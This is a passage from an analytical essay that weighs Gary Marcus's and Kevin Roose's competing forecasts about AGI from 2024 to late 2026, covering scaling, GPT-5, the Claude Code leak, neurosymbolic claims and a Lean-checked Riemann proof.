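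His forecast about architects covers a period that has barely begun. The strongest evidence against it comes from the payments company Stripe, which tested Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. Anthropic reported that the model made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The size of a codebase evidently no longer prevents AI from working on it. But such a migration applies a decision that someone has already made, and an architect's job is mostly to make those decisions. Together with the DeepMind figure, this suggests that big projects still needed people in late 2026. It gives no good reason to expect that they will still need them in 2035, let alone 2045.

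### Marcus praises Claude Code

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that allowed outsiders to read the source code of Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent, a program that lets a language model read a project's files, edit them and run commands. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the leak exposed more than 512,000 lines.

On 11 April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applied the title to Claude Code and called it "impressive and possibly game-changing". He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line part of its code with 486 points where fixed IF-THEN rules determine what the program does next. He considered this classical symbolic AI. He argued that Anthropic had found it couldn't trust a pure language model and had therefore built a neurosymbolic system, as he had recommended for 25 years. He wrote that this design, rather than scaling, made Claude Code better.

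Critics answered that print.ts is ordinary software. According to an AI-generated report from gentic.news (2026), it runs the agent's main loop, limits the rate of requests, handles logins to Amazon's cloud service and does similar tasks. The report also attributes the function's unwieldy size to Anthropic's push to have AI write all its code. If that is right, a language model probably wrote the rules that Marcus credits. Other critics objected that nearly every AI product contains some conventional code, and that if a model with a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic, the big companies adopted the approach years ago. Even Bing's 2023 chatbot combined a language model with a search engine, and Marcus had treated its failures as failures of deep learning.

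Some unfairly accused Marcus of changing his position. His 2022 essay had already called for supplementing deep learning with symbols, as he pointed out in a post that traeai republished. He counted code interpreters and tool use as part of the same "absolute vindication".

Those are much better examples than print.ts. An agent can run the code it wrote, read the exact error message and try again. The compiler or test that produces the message follows fixed rules, and Marcus is right that this makes a language model more reliable. He also claims that Claude Code owes its quality to these parts and not to better models. Testing that would require running the same model with and without the surrounding program, then running weaker and stronger models inside that program. Leaked source code can't provide this comparison.

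Marcus kept his doubts about AI-written software. He wrote that Claude Code "ain't perfect, or even close", and in a footnote he called its symbolic code a mess. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he described the neurosymbolic approach as a starting point and not a panacea. He told an audience of software developers in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* that the advances still missing, such as better internal models of the world, would take at least a decade.

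## Is AGI near? The dispute from December 2024 to December 2026

In December 2024 Casey Newton, Roose's podcast co-host, published the essay *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that critics outside the industry were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while the people building it kept raising the ceiling. Newton associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that LLMs were a passing folly. The journalist Max Read quoted the essay at length in his newsletter, *Read Max*, in March 2025.

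Marcus replied that he always says AGI will come, "just not soon", and that he had told Newton so by email. He agreed with Newton that governments should start preparing immediately. He wrote that he would bet a lot that LLMs were bringing diminishing returns, but not "the entire species", and that a global treaty could take a decade. They disagreed mainly about how soon AGI would come and whether LLMs could get there.

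### Two forecasts from March 2025

On 14 March 2025, Roose wrote in *Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready* that AI systems had begun to surpass humans in mathematics, coding, medical diagnosis and other fields. He forecast that "very soon", probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly in 2025, one or more companies would claim to have created AGI. He expected people to argue about whether it was "real" AGI, but thought this would mostly not matter because humans would be losing their "monopoly on human-level intelligence".

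The column also warned that journalists, institutions and the public were all underestimating AGI, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview with Read in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. That warning doesn't depend on Roose's exact dates. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate, governments should start early even if AGI is 15 years away, which is close to what Marcus had told Newton.

Marcus does not appear to have written a post about this column, but he had argued against its main idea earlier that month. In his reply to Ezra Klein, Marcus named Roose and Newton among the people who thought AGI was imminent. He put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero" and described three ways things could go:

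- Researchers solve all the remaining problems at about the same time. Hallucinations, which made up a third of answers on one recent measure, drop to almost none, and planning and reasoning become dependable too. Marcus compared this to a cartoon in which a scientist's equations include the step "and then a miracle occurs".
- Some problems fall within two or three years and others take longer.
- AGI is impossible.

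He considered the second by far the most plausible, because the four abilities he thought LLMs lacked had been unsolved problems for 25 years. He also saw a practical danger in assuming the first. Export controls on chips and the huge investment in data centres both rested on the belief that LLMs would soon become AGI. If they didn't, the United States would have wasted money that could have supported research on other approaches.

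This is a good argument against expecting a sudden jump to perfect reliability, but AGI may not require one. By the definition that Marcus and Roose both used, AGI only has to match humans at almost any cognitive task, and humans misremember and miscalculate. Marcus wrote in a footnote that AGI "really shouldn't" make arithmetic errors, but that is a stricter standard, and a system could meet the definition while still making them.

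The two forecasts also differ in that Roose predicted what a company would say, while Marcus predicted what a system would be able to do. Both men will have been right if a company announces AGI in 2027 and the system turns out to be unreliable. Roose also claimed that the broader point "will be true" whatever critics say about definitions. That claim does conflict with Marcus's view, but it is much harder to test.

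### What would count as AGI

Read wanted journalists to stop using the term "AGI" altogether. He used AI to transcribe recordings and wrote that its output had become much more reliable since 2022, but he argued that AGI had no agreed test and that people used the term for anything from a science-fiction apocalypse to a chatbot that could handle office email. He also disliked the idea of a single moment of arrival, because it turned a gradual process that was already under way into a deadline that everyone could only wait and prepare for.

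One of the few verifiable definitions of AGI was financial. According to The Information, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI once its systems could earn its early investors the maximum profits they were due, about $100 billion. OpenAI's board would decide, at its "reasonable discretion", whether that had happened. Read told CJR that declaring AGI would let OpenAI end its relationship with Microsoft, so journalists who treated AGI as a real threshold were doing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a favour.

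This is awkward for Roose's forecast because a company might claim AGI for profit or avoid the claim to escape regulation, and neither decision would reveal much about the system. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have formally announced that it had built AGI, though Roose's forecast still has a year to run.

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 on 16 April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it "AGI, seriously". Marcus replied in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* that even "Kevin (AGI will be here in three years) Roose" wouldn't have gone that far. He cited a test by the sceptic Colin Fraser in which o3 got about 87 per cent of additions right, whereas any calculator would have got them all right. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is much more optimistic about AI, called o3 at best "jagged" AGI, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor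 at others that looked no harder.

In 2026 Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this confused success on tests with general intelligence. Companies can train models on questions much like those in a benchmark, and the models may then do worse on real problems that differ only slightly. The term AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and Marcus and his coauthors thought current systems still fell short of it. The systems lacked lasting goals and relied on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

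They also argued that a correct answer does not show how a system reached it. In one study, LLMs often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but gave confident verdicts where people held back for lack of evidence. This result is useful because it identifies a situation in which the models behave worse. The general argument is weaker, because a system that did almost every cognitive task as well as a person would meet the definition Marcus accepted in 2025, however strangely it worked. Under that definition, a different mechanism matters only if it leads to different results in some cases.

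### Has scaling stopped working?

Much of Marcus's confidence about timing came from his view that scaling had failed. In February 2025, Marcus's *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) described about half a trillion dollars of investment as a bet on an idea he had long thought unlikely to work. His main example was GPT-4.5. In his post on Klein, he wrote that OpenAI had spent more than two years on the model, had meant it to be GPT-5, and had called it GPT-4.5 instead when it disappointed. It was also very expensive to use. He added that Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was 15 times the size of Grok 2 and had also disappointed people.

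These are reasons to doubt that a bigger model will be enough of an improvement to justify its cost. By then, however, companies could also improve their models with reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and tools. Longer reasoning takes more computing power each time someone uses a model, but it does not require a larger model.

The difference was already visible in early 2025. When Marcus published mistakes that ChatGPT had made, including leaving states out of a list of the United States, a critic repeated his questions. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reports that Marcus had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, and that the reasoning model o1 made none of the same mistakes. Marcus could fairly answer, as he had told Newton, that fixing particular examples doesn't remove the general weakness. But GPT-4o's mistakes could not show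 what the best systems were unable to do.

The dispute intensified after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In a guest essay for the Times, *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus argued that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam". He listed the model's failures at simple mathematics, counting and old riddles, and called the chances of AGI by 2027 remote.

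In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model and was almost certainly smaller than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had designed it to use computing power efficiently. Marcus replied that it was surely larger than the original GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had given up on larger models, this was even better evidence of diminishing returns. OpenAI had not published the models' sizes. Mowshowitz conceded that making models bigger had lost ground to other methods because of the cost, but pointed out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 had already shown this.

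They were closer on that point than their tone suggests. They mainly disagreed about whether AI as a whole was slowing down, and Mowshowitz had the better evidence. GPT-5 was a major advance over GPT-4 on benchmarks, as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. It felt smaller because companies had released many models in between. In July 2025 AI systems had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In a 2022 survey, forecasters with strong records had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists at 8.6 per cent.

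Marcus might say that some of this progress vindicates him, since he regards tools and code interpreters as neurosymbolic. But he expected AGI to take a long time partly because he thought it required new ideas. If reasoning models and tools are among those ideas, companies found them quickly and added them to LLMs without starting over. That is a reason to expect AGI sooner.

Critics also objected to Marcus's examples. Mowshowitz complained that GPT-5 counts correctly in ordinary use, that Marcus had relied on a single counting question designed to trip it up, and that the "old riddles" were familiar ones with the details changed. The mathematician Daniel Litt agreed that frontier models can be made to fail at basic mathematics, but thought the essay would mislead Times readers about their abilities. Trick questions are a reasonable way to test whether a model has understood a riddle or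 only recognised it, but they are a bad guide to how often it will fail people who aren't trying to trick it, which is mostly what newspaper readers will want to know.

Marcus was then asked on X about AGI in four to 15 years. He answered that he might agree to eight to 15 but that four seemed "awfully unlikely", which implies AGI between about 2033 and 2040. Mowshowitz called this highly reasonable but also "crazy soon", and doubted that anyone would have guessed it from the Times essay. He himself could see a case for a best guess as early as 2028 or later than 2040. He also thought Anthropic's hope of building "powerful AI" by the end of 2026 was too optimistic, and noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been wrong about how fast AI would take over the writing of code. Errors like that gave Marcus good reason to discount the companies' forecasts.

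### The Riemann proof and the question of reliability

The most impressive result of the period came from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. They checked whether the code stated the right conjecture, whether it proved what it stated, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean.

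In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that AGI would not have needed the brilliant mathematician who guided Claude for months. The proof ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus had heard, contained no new techniques. It also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years writing. Nothing like this exists for biology or business. He compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, an astonishing achievement that didn't generalise to much else.

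His point about checking is the strongest. Claude could fail thousands of times on the way to a proof, because Lean would reject the failures and only the final version had to be right. A doctor or a lawyer has no such program to catch a model's mistakes. The proof therefore shows what Claude can do at its best, but little about how often it is wrong.

The other points are weaker. Needing help with a problem that had gone unsolved since 1859 does not distinguish an AI from a human expert. Not all AI mathematics needs so much guidance, either. According to a Quanta report that Torres summarises, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The complaint about length was soon out of date. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines by 26 November. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also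 use Claude to write software, summarise documents and answer questions about almost anything.

Medicine, where no program can check every answer, gives a better idea of the reliability problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited *The illusion of readiness in health AI*, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable when the material changed slightly. The models also gave fluent but flawed reasoning. A model that can answer without the information it should need is probably relying on familiar patterns in the test. But Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, so their results can't show how reliable models were in late 2026.

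Even a low error rate matters in long tasks. If nothing catches errors along the way, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent. In mathematics, Lean catches the errors, which is why a model can prove a famous conjecture and still be a risky choice for a long job that nobody checks.

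### Where the two men stood in late 2026

Roose was increasingly struck by how differently people experienced AI. In January 2026 he wrote on X that he had "never seen such a yawning inside/outside gap". He wrote, half-jokingly, that people in San Francisco were putting teams of AI agents in charge of their lives, while restrictive rules at work might leave a generation of office workers permanently behind. A year earlier he had complained of a "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Read thought that columnists who wrote this way were mostly answering dismissive strangers on social media rather than more careful critics. The January post has a similar weakness, because heavy use of AI by enthusiasts in San Francisco doesn't show that it improves their decisions.

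By September 2026 Roose had left the Times, and NPR (2026) announced that he and Newton would make a podcast, *Machine Gods*. They introduced it in October with a joint essay on what they called "AI realism". According to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they placed themselves between those who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible and sceptics "such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender", who think critical flaws will keep LLMs from reaching anything like superintelligence. This appears to be the first time Roose named Marcus in print. He cited Marcus as an example of a sceptic and was not replying to any of Marcus's posts.

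This description of Marcus was fairer than Newton's in 2024, because it concerned the limits of LLMs and did not suggest that he thought superintelligence might never come. The pair also wrote that both camps reflected self-interest. They may be right, but neither Marcus's reputation as a sceptic nor Roose's new book about the race to build superintelligence, *The AGI Chronicles*, is evidence about whether the flaws are real or AGI is close.

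Marcus, meanwhile, was writing more about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued on 13 November that training costs were rising, competition was pushing prices down and profits were still hard to make. He allowed that there was "an argument that things are improving" but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the trillions being invested. Whether that investment pays off is a different question from whether AGI is near, because companies could build extremely capable systems and still lose money on them, especially if several rivals had systems just as good.

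At a conference in Dubai in December, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and repeated that current systems lacked reliability and deep understanding, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Some forecasters strongly disagree. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 per cent chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, and expected superintelligence in 2027. His opponent, Ege Erdil, put that chance at about 20 per cent and gave 2040 as his middle estimate for the full automation of work. Erdil's date is at the far end of Marcus's range, but even he thought the situation serious enough that governments needed a plan.
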